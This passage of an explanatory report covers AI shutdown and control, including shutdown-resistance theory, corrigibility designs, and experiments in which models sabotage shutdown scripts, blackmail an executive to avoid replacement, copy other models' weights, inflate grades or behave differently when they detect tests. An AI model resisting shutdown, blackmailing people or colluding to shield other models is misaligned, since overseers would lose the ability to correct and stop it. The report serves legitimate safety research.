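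Any of these measures would immediately harm people, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all use the internet. They would also leave every existing copy running. Responders would have to find the copies without the network they normally use to coordinate, and perhaps without the remote access they would need to inspect the machines.

Vermeer's third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up their capacity so that the AI could not. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue copies and delete them. Defenders could run such a program on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But to beat the rogue AI, the program would need to be nearly as independent, and people might lose control of it too. Vermeer considers this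 approach more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative.

Overall, he finds that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. This finding is limited because he deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centres, and assumed that the United States had to act alone and quickly. He concludes that countries should plan a joint response before a crisis, when many local shutdowns could do less harm than a single global one. The doubling example also supports a joint response, since a joint effort that keeps removing copies needs to reach only a little over half of them every 6 hours.

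Barnett and colleagues also mention electromagnetic weapons, partial grid shutdowns and cyber weapons as last resorts, but again doubt that these would work against copies on personal computers. Their remaining emergency measure is circuit breakers for systems such as the stock market, the power grid and supply chains, so that a failure in one part does not bring down the rest. This does not require anyone to find a copy. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically after a steep fall, whatever caused it.

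## Why a capable system might resist shutdown

Closing a gateway, withholding a chip's licence and searching for escaped copies all become harder if the AI system resists. The theory of why it might resist predates today's language models and does not depend on the machine being conscious or afraid.

### From a goal to self-preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers build the system. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it would rate shutdown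 very low.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell used a robot that fetches coffee. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, which Conitzer (2026) quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Russell wrote that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument has four premises:

1. The system pursues a goal.
2. If people switch it off, it will probably not reach the goal.
3. It can work this out.
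4. It can do something that makes a shutdown less likely.

If all four hold, the system has a reason to prevent shutdown. It doesn't need to want to live. The robot in this example has no reason to resist being scrapped once it has delivered the coffee. Readers who object to saying that a machine "wants" or "prefers" something can take these words to mean that it acts as if it did.

Suppose the robot values delivering the coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and estimates a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9. If it could disable the switch with certainty and without otherwise risking the delivery, its expected value would be 1, so disabling the switch is worth up to 0.1 to it. The robot would accept a detour to the switch that lowered its chance of delivering the coffee by 5 percentage points, but not one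 that lowered it by 15.

The incentive to resist shutdown is stronger for longer jobs. If the robot has a 1 percent chance of being switched off each hour, the chance of a shutdown is 1 percent during a one-hour job and 63 percent during a 100-hour job. Disabling the switch at the start of the longer job would be worth up to 63 percent of the job's value.

The conclusion depends heavily on the robot valuing nothing but coffee. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes an extreme case of the chess robot. Nothing in the robot's goal counts against murder, so it has a reason to kill the roboticist if he keeps trying to unplug it. Some goals do not lead to self-preservation. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro allowed for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but considered them irrelevant to most real systems. Conitzer explores deliberately giving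 an AI that goal as a safety measure.

### Thornley's three theorems

An agent designed differently from the coffee robot might avoid this problem. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Thornley argues that such an agent would be hard to design. It would have to shut down when someone pressed a button, not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The operators of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, stay in control because it does not know that they can shut it down and has no way to stop them. Thornley is concerned with agents that know they can be shut down and could interfere with the shutdown.

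His first theorem connects an agent's preferences to what it does about the button. Suppose the chance of a press is 10 percent if the agent does nothing, 2 percent if it tries to prevent the press, and 60 percent if it tries to cause it. An agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, because this makes that outcome 8 percentage points more likely. For the same reason, an agent that prefers what happens when the button is pressed will try to cause the press.

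An agent might prefer shutdown because it expects to do badly if it continues. For example, a robot might gain a point for each cup it delivers and lose three for each one it spills. If its arm is faulty, it might expect to finish the day with minus six points by continuing to work, but with zero if somebody presses the shutdown button now. It could get the button pressed by faking a breakdown or by alarming its owner into pressing it. A kill switch that works perfectly could therefore encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop.

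The theorem needs six conditions. The agent must:

- rank two prospects the same way whatever other options it has;
- rank prospects consistently, so that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- prefer a higher chance of the outcome it likes better;
- not care about shifts of probability between outcomes it likes equally;
- think at least one step ahead;
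- be indifferent to tampering as such, caring only about the results.

The last condition is the most obvious one to attack, since developers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering.

The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why a useful agent will often have such a preference. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is exactly indifferent, any slight improvement to either prospect would make the agent prefer that one.

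In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run. It prefers four facts in a long run to three in a long run, so it must also prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of one short run and one long run, the agent can lack a preference in at most six, so it has a preference in at least 30. The shutdown button determines how long a run lasts, so the agent will often care whether it is pressed.

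The first theorem assumes that tampering takes no effort or resources. In practice, tampering would take time and computing power, which might be enough to discourage it. The third theorem concerns patient agents, meaning those that will sometimes accept less now to get more later. It again requires the agent's preferences to be complete, consistent and independent of what other options are available. The agent must also judge a run only by when the button is pressed and how well the agent does at each step.

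Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it expects somebody to press its shutdown button tonight, and it can spend today preventing that instead of doing research, it will give up today's 50 facts for tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent would give up more. An agent that preferred to be shut down could make a similar sacrifice to bring that about. Developers could train agents to be impatient, but an agent that ignored tomorrow would be little use for any job that requires planning.

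Thornley offers the theorems as a guide for designers. To be certain that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, designers must make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley found none that they could clearly drop while keeping the agent both useful and easy to shut down, though he has since worked on dropping the completeness condition. But violating a condition doesn't guarantee safety. The proofs don't cover an agent with inconsistent preferences, for example, but such an agent might still sometimes resist shutdown.

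### What the power-seeking results prove

Thornley's theorems take an agent's preferences as given. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many possible goals would favour staying on. They studied simplified worlds with a finite number of situations, where a reward function scores each situation. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible score.

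*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him and the game ends, but if he goes right, he can still reach thousands of other situations. The paper reduces this to three possible endings: the ghost, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to them. The ghost gets the 10 in two of these and a fruit gets it in the other four, so twice as many scorings favour survival. If there were 99 fruits and every ending had a different score, the ghost would get the highest score in only one scoring out of 100.

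Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. In many environments where shutdown is a dead end and other actions keep more options open, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. "Most" here refers to a count of the ways to rearrange the rewards among possible situations. It is not the probability that an AI system will resist shutdown, because developers do not choose reward functions at random. The proofs also assume that the agent can see everything relevant and always acts optimally, which real AI systems do not. They do not show that an agent that keeps its options open will take power away from people.

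Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and showed that the tendency appears whenever a decision procedure is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from the ghost to the fruit. This covers many more systems, but it also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. A program that picks an ending at random counts as retargetable, and it avoids the ghost two times out of three only because there are two fruits and one ghost. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because people want to direct useful systems to many tasks.

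Turning such counts into a forecast requires knowing which goals training is likely to produce. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and concluded that it would very probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls this assumption implausible. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, even if albino snakes never came up in training. Models do sometimes fail in unfamiliar situations, but they don't choose at random there. The power-seeking results show that developers have many bad goals to rule out, but not that they will fail to do so.

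### A system that also values obedience

Thorstad's main objection to the coffee-robot argument is that real systems may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on can help with one goal and still be a bad choice overall. If the coffee robot counts disobeying its owner as a loss of 0.2, it will leave the switch alone, because disabling the switch gains it at most 0.1.

This works only while the loss from disobeying is larger than the gain. If the same robot took on a job worth ten coffees, with the same 10 percent chance of shutdown, disabling the switch would be worth up to one coffee, five times the loss. Thornley warns that an aversion to tampering might fail like this, lasting throughout training but giving way when the system meets a bigger opportunity than any it has seen.

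Thorstad also argues that the first theorem leaves out the effect of asking the system to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. For an AI system, the request is also evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose the robot learns from its owner's shout that there is a 30 percent chance it is about to scald a child, which it counts as a loss of 10. The expected value of carrying on is then at most 1 − 3 = −2, so the robot prefers to stop.

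The robot in this example stops because it cares about the child and believes the shout. If it valued only coffee, it would infer from the warning that the owner was about to reach for the switch, and it would have a reason to hurry. Thorstad replies that people who expect resistance must defend the assumption that AI systems will care so little about human wishes. Thornley argues that human preferences are complicated and that nobody yet knows how to make a system follow them reliably, but he does not prove that AI systems will care so little about them.

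Thorstad also argues that human extinction would ruin most goals, so a system with almost any concern for people would have a strong reason to accept shutdown before causing it. This is a good objection to arguments that infer human extinction directly from self-preservation, but it helps less in smaller emergencies. People would still need to stop an agent that broke into a company's servers to finish a job, but that agent would threaten little that it values and so would have less reason to accept shutdown.

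### Training a system to comply

Developers can also reward compliance directly. They might put an agent in an environment where it can block a person from reaching the shutdown button, and give it a lower reward whenever it does. After enough attempts, the agent reliably stands aside.

Thornley worries that the system may have learned to avoid only that one trick. It could still talk the person out of pressing the button, build a decoy button, ask another agent to interfere, or create a version of itself that ignores the signal. Developers could train against each of these, but they couldn't be sure they had thought of everything, and nobody understands the inside of these systems well enough to check whether a system has learned to avoid resisting shutdown in general.

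Thorstad thinks this gets the burden of proof wrong, because an agent needs special training against tampering only if it is otherwise inclined to resist. He argues that imperfect obedience need not be dangerous, and gives the example of his dog, which does not always obey him but will not eat him. Evidence that models apply what they learn to new cases supports him, since a model that has learned to honour one kind of request to stop will probably honour similar ones. But a control meant for emergencies also has to work in rare cases, and a model that usually complies could still fail to stop in one of them.

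### Do language models have goals at all?

The theorems describe agents whose choices fit a consistent ranking of outcomes. A language model may not be such an agent, because its choices can change with the wording of a request. Even Turner and Tadepalli caution that training with rewards does not necessarily produce a system that tries to maximise reward. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay from Human Progress, goes further, arguing that fears of self-preservation treat AI as if it had evolved like an animal, whereas people design its goals and control them from outside.

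The comparison with animals does not refute the argument, which depends on a system having a goal, not on its having evolved. The objection that models lack stable goals is more serious. If a model has no goal once a task is over, it has no reason to protect itself between tasks or to prepare today to resist a shutdown next month. It could still resist shutdown during a task, like the coffee robot, whose goal also ends once it has fetched the coffee.

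A model without a clear goal might also fail to stop. Conitzer notes that a prompt is only one of the influences on a language model's output. A model that has learned always to complete its assignments might finish the job before obeying an instruction to shut down quickly, out of a habit from training rather than any calculation about survival.

Those who expect resistance reply that AI companies are trying to build systems that work on one project for days or weeks. Such a system has to keep its aim through interruptions and be patient in the sense of Thornley's third theorem, giving up small gains now for larger ones later. Training on long tasks may therefore produce more lasting goals, but the theory does not prove that it will. The OpenAI model that kept trying to get past the limits of its sandbox is consistent with this argument, though persistence at one task does not show that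 a system has a goal that lasts beyond the task.

### Which premises grow stronger with capability

To resist shutdown, a system must work out that one is coming and find a way to prevent it. Systems become more likely to have both abilities as they improve. MuZero, which plays games, has neither. An agent that reads its operator's email might learn of a planned shutdown, and one that can copy a working model to another computer has a way to continue its task afterwards.

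It is less certain that more capable systems will have stronger goals. Customers will probably give them longer jobs, which raises both the chance of an interruption and the amount of work lost. More capable systems should also be better at understanding what people want, including when people want them to stop. That makes obedience easier for a system that already values it, but a system can understand what people want without caring about it.

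A system can also start to resist shutdown when it becomes more capable, even if its goals stay the same. Suppose the coffee robot loses time worth 0.02 when it tries to disable the switch. If the attempt has a 10 percent chance of working, the expected gain is only 0.01, a tenth of the original 0.1, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If a more capable version has a 90 percent chance, the expected gain is 0.09, so it tries to disable the switch. An owner who had repeatedly seen the weaker version leave the switch alone could have mistaken this for obedience.

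## Tests of whether current models resist shutdown

In theory, a system with an unfinished goal has a reason to keep itself running. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models act this way, usually by giving a model a task and interrupting it.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the self-copying experiment, ran the best-known of these tests in 2025. It gave each model a computer and some simple maths problems, which the model had to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut the computer down. The model could make the request and accept the shutdown, or interfere with the shutdown program and finish the problems.

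In the first round, Palisade told each model in advance to allow a shutdown. Three OpenAI models sometimes interfered anyway: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed the shutdown every time. When Palisade removed the instruction, o3's count rose from 7 to 79.

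Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade then ran a larger study of thirteen models, which Thorstad summarises. With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the message said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the message said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

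BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* notes that models in Palisade's tests also resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and the result is surprising because developers generally train models to give those instructions more weight than what a user types. With the shutdown instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs, although it had interfered only once in 100 runs in the first round. A company that put a shutdown rule in its agent's system prompt might therefore get less obedience than it expected.

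Thorstad objects that this was a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The o4-mini result weakens the point about Grok 4. As for the low stakes, a model that tampers with a shutdown program to finish a few math problems might do more to finish something important, or it might have tampered only because nothing important depended on the shutdown.

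### Were the models only confused?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, offered a simpler explanation. It argued that the user had asked the models to solve all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without making clear which instruction took priority.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the warning. This was stricter than Palisade's measure, because a model that tried to save its work before accepting the shutdown also failed.

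| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer instruction also told the model to comply by continuing to request problems. Gemini had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, and the researchers had to count that as a failure. The same wording ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. In an independent check published by BlueDot, with 100 runs per version, o4-mini resisted in about 15 percent of runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's.

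Finding no resistance in a test does not show that a model will never resist. A model that resists in 0.3 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. With only 100 runs, a model that resists 3 percent of the time has about the same chance of showing none.

Palisade had also found that stronger wording reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it", according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the experiment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a follow-up with a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced resistance without ending it.

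DeepMind and Palisade Research disagree less about the cause than this exchange suggests. DeepMind argued that the experiment was no evidence of a survival drive, but Palisade had not relied on one. Palisade wrote in a fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, that models had resisted to keep pursuing their goals and that training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks.

People still disagree about how reassuring it is that better wording fixed the problem. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, and that the clearer instruction merely outweighed this. One of the researchers replied that working this out for a task the user has just assigned is no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both readings fit the data. The practical difficulty for an operator is that somebody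 has to write the right instruction before the emergency, which nobody may have foreseen.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models could instead try to prevent a shutdown by pressuring the person responsible for it. *Agentic misalignment* describes fictional companies in which a model managed the email and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that day and was having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models.

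In one version, the model had instructions to serve American interests, and its replacement would have different goals. In another, it had no assigned goal, and the replacement would have the same priorities and simply perform better. These are the blackmail rates for half of the models:

| Model | Replacement with a conflict of goals | Replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
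| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never used blackmail unless replacement threatened an assigned goal. The assigned goal made little difference to how often Claude Opus 4 used blackmail. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that shutting them down must be a mistake because they had served the company well, or that they doubted the replacement model had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail had a mixture of causes.

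Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. The effect was much weaker than that of DeepMind's clearer wording in the maths test, but Anthropic's instruction did not tell the model to accept replacement.

The main objection is that the scenarios were contrived, which Anthropic largely concedes. Its researchers kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they removed the honest alternatives, for example by making the chief executive unreachable. In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported that such behaviour came largely from prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Without that language, which companies almost never use in practice, the risk dropped to almost nothing.

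The rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail somebody in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the results, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the contrived scenario does not fully explain the blackmail. Most of the other companies' models also used blackmail, although Anthropic had not adjusted the prompts for them, and no model did so without a threat or a conflict of goals. Claude Opus 4's 86 percent blackmail rate in the version without an assigned goal is also hard to attribute to language about goals.

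### Models that protect other models

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether one model would prevent another's shutdown. In their scenarios, which Kahn describes, an AI agent had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model's weights, and doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts neither asked the agent to protect the other model nor stressed the importance of the task.

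All seven models tested sometimes protected another model from shutdown by inflating its grades, disabling its shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical.

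Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials with another model present and in 1 percent without one.

These scenarios were also artificial and involved a fictional company called OpenBrain. But when the researchers repeated the weight-copying test in two programs that companies use to run agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. This matters for kill switches because companies increasingly use one AI agent to supervise another. If the supervising agent hides the other agent's bad results to protect it, people may not realize that they need to shut it down.

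### Newer models and an order they can check

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a paper Thornley co-wrote, reports the largest recent test, which covers newer models and more ordinary work. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each off partway through, inserted a request to stop and observed what the model did next.

The researchers tested seven models on 150 recordings, making six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. Two-thirds of the recordings came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of programming and computer-administration tasks. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

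An agent that receives an unexpected order to stop might reasonably suspect an attacker, so the researchers also let the models ask for verification of the operator's digital signature. With this option, models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

The researchers first ran a smaller test without the signature check. They also hid 32 forged stop requests in files and other data that the agents read. The right response to these was to keep working. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

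| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

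Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone, while Qwen ignored every forgery and nearly half of the genuine requests. An operator needs a model that reliably stops for genuine requests and ignores forged ones, and neither model did both. The check seems to help a great deal, especially with Claude Fable 5, but it may not account for all of the improvement. The version with the check also specified which operator to trust and included a reminder in each request that the model could verify it. These additions may have made models more willing to stop even when they verified nothing.

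Some agents confirmed that an order was genuine and still did not stop. These cases made up 61 percent of the failures on SWE-chat, or just under 1 percent of all tests there. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown order and then asked to postpone it because it had not submitted its finished work. The researchers' strict scoring slightly inflates the failures, because the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" option in 18.5 percent of the SWE-chat failures.

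On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most agents that failed to comply issued the next command without saying they refused. An operator who watched only for refusal messages would miss these agents.

### Whether resistance is rising or falling

Grok 4 resisted in 72 percent of Palisade's runs despite an instruction to allow shutdown. A year later, Grok 4.6 failed to stop in 0.4 percent of tests on Terminal-Bench, or 7.3 percent without the signature check. The two tests differ too much to prove that resistance fell. In Palisade's experiment, accepting the shutdown meant running a command that would end the task, and the model could tamper with the mechanism. In ShutdownMod, the later test, the model only had to reply that it was stopping, and the researchers blocked any commands it issued on the benchmark tasks. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that had persuaded its operator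 never to send the shutdown request would have scored as fully compliant.

Results depend heavily on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, almost always obeyed a genuine order to stop its own work, but it frequently copied another model's weights to save them from deletion. Running Palisade's original experiment on the 2026 models would show much better how resistance to shutdown has changed.

The evidence on whether more capable models resist shutdown more is also mixed. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences in questionnaires for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased their stated preference for avoiding shutdown. The three most capable models Palisade tested resisted shutdown the most when they were given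 no instruction. In ShutdownMod, however, Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, had the highest failure rate on two of the three sets of recordings, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 had some of the lowest. Developers may have become better at training models to stop, in which case capability alone does not determine whether a model resists shutdown.

A model that obeys stop requests may still disregard other limits. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Studies of the model's internal workings suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them.

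### When a model recognises a test

Low rates of resistance are less reassuring if models know they are being tested, because they may behave differently when they believe a situation is real. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting in the blackmail scenario, whether the situation was real. Over 500 runs, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of those it called real and 6.5 percent of those it called a test. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

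This makes it hard to interpret a fall in resistance over time, because newer models may be better at spotting tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Researchers can count such remarks, but according to the card for Mythos 5, that model did not always state its awareness. Lee and colleagues cite audits of Claude Mythos that found this unspoken awareness in shutdown scenarios.

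Recognizing a possible test can also make a model appear more resistant to shutdown, because it may treat the shutdown as an obstacle to beat in a game. In 89 percent of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite an advance instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle it was supposed to solve.

One remedy is to make tests look more like real work. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The two sets of benchmark tasks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for transcripts of actual use. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5, stopped every time in these more realistic tests. This is the best evidence so far that some models don't stop only because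 they recognise a test, though the tested models may notice clues that the judges missed.

The developers' sessions scored only 0.43 before the researchers inserted the shutdown request, so the request itself made them look like tests. A model that received a genuine shutdown order in an emergency might therefore mistake it for a test, and the experiments give conflicting evidence about what it would do in that case.

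### Task completion, confusion or self-preservation

A model that fails to stop may be trying to finish its task, may have misunderstood which instruction comes first, or may be protecting itself. These explanations predict different results if researchers change one feature of the test at a time:

| Change to the test | If it is finishing the task | If it is confused | If it is protecting itself |
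|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is done | Resistance ends | Resistance ends | Resistance continues |
| A clear order puts shutdown first | Resistance may continue | Resistance ends | Resistance may continue |
| Another system will finish the task | Resistance falls | Little change | Resistance continues |
| The model faces deletion instead of a pause, with the task lost either way | No change | No change | Resistance rises |

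DeepMind's results fit confusion best, but ShutdownMod shows that confusion does not explain every failure. On SWE-bench, failures to comply rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the work to 1.2 percent near the end, and more models said that they had nearly finished. That pattern fits task completion as an explanation. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's failures came mostly near the start and coincided with doubts about whether the order was genuine.

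Self-preservation is the hardest of the three to establish. Claude Opus 4's behaviour is the strongest evidence for it, because the model resisted replacement by a system that would have done the same job better. But the model may not have believed what the emails said about its replacement. Self-preservation also can't directly explain why models protected one another. Song's team suggested several possible causes, including role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned from safety training.

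The last experiment in the table is the most likely to settle the question. DeepMind came close to running it when it told Gemini that a newer model would replace it, but only with the clear instruction, which had already ended all resistance. A better version would use the less clear instruction, under which Gemini failed to comply in 16 percent of runs, and compare a temporary pause with permanent deletion. With 1,000 runs of each, a difference of five percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers would also have to check that the threat of deletion did not make the test easier to recognise.

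An operator in an emergency may not care which explanation is true, because an agent that keeps running does the same damage in each case. Song made this point about her own results. LawAI's commentary on Anthropic's experiments similarly argued that incentives can explain the models' behaviour whether or not the models have "true" intentions.

The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy. Clearer orders and signatures can fix confusion. An agent that puts its task first needs training to accept interruption, or an operator who can cut it off without its cooperation. A model that valued its own survival for its own sake might also act to protect itself when it had no task, before anyone considered shutting it down. ShutdownMod could not detect this because it tested only whether models would stop assigned work.

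## Designs meant to make a system accept shutdown

Developers can train a model to stop when told to, and this worked in most of the recent tests. Some researchers want to go further and design a system whose goals, or way of learning, give it no reason to resist. Most of their designs are for simple mathematical agents, because researchers can prove what such an agent will do.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out requirements for a system that accepts shutdown. A corrigible agent at least tolerates people's attempts to alter it or switch it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures or reports the damage, and any agents it builds must be corrigible too. A good design should therefore make the agent leave its shutdown button alone and keep the button working, as well as obey a stop command.

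Soares and colleagues do not think penalties for tampering are enough, because the agent would still gain from staying on. They compare adding penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster to counteract a heating coil that burns the bread.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that prefers to survive has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's goal so that it values the explosion exactly as much as continuing to operate.

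Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores the result by its normal goal. If somebody does, it uses a separate goal that rewards shutting down. If that reward is too low, the agent has a reason to prevent a press, and if it is too high, to cause one. To balance the two cases, they add a compensating term to the shutdown score:

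compensation = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

Suppose a construction agent expects 100 points from its work if nobody presses the shutdown button and 0 from shutting down. The design adds 100 points of compensation if someone presses the button, so the agent expects 100 points either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will shut down after a press and will not give up even a fraction of a point to make a press more or less likely.

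But the compensation also removes any reason for the agent to keep the button working. Suppose the agent has to write software for its cranes. Software that halts the cranes on a shutdown signal leaves its scores unchanged. Software that ignores the signal is slightly quicker to write, which raises the normal score to 101, but the cranes would keep moving after a press, which scores −1,000 under the shutdown goal. The compensation becomes 101 − (−1,000) = 1,101, so the agent's total after a press is 101. Because the agent expects 101 points whether or not the button is pressed, it chooses the software that ignores the signal. Greater damage would not change its choice, because the compensation grows with the damage.

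The agent may also press its own button after bad luck. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an expected score of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the compensation raises the score after a press to 10 too. The agent builds the arm even though the arm cannot affect the coin. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after every bad result, so that people would press it.

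Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about probabilities might fix the coin problem. They saw no easy fix for the crane problem, because the agent's compensation for damage is central to the method. They also noted that somebody has to define "shut down". An agent running a building site might endanger people nearby if it gave up control immediately, but if it dismantled everything first, part of it would have to keep running for days.

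### Learning that ignores interruptions

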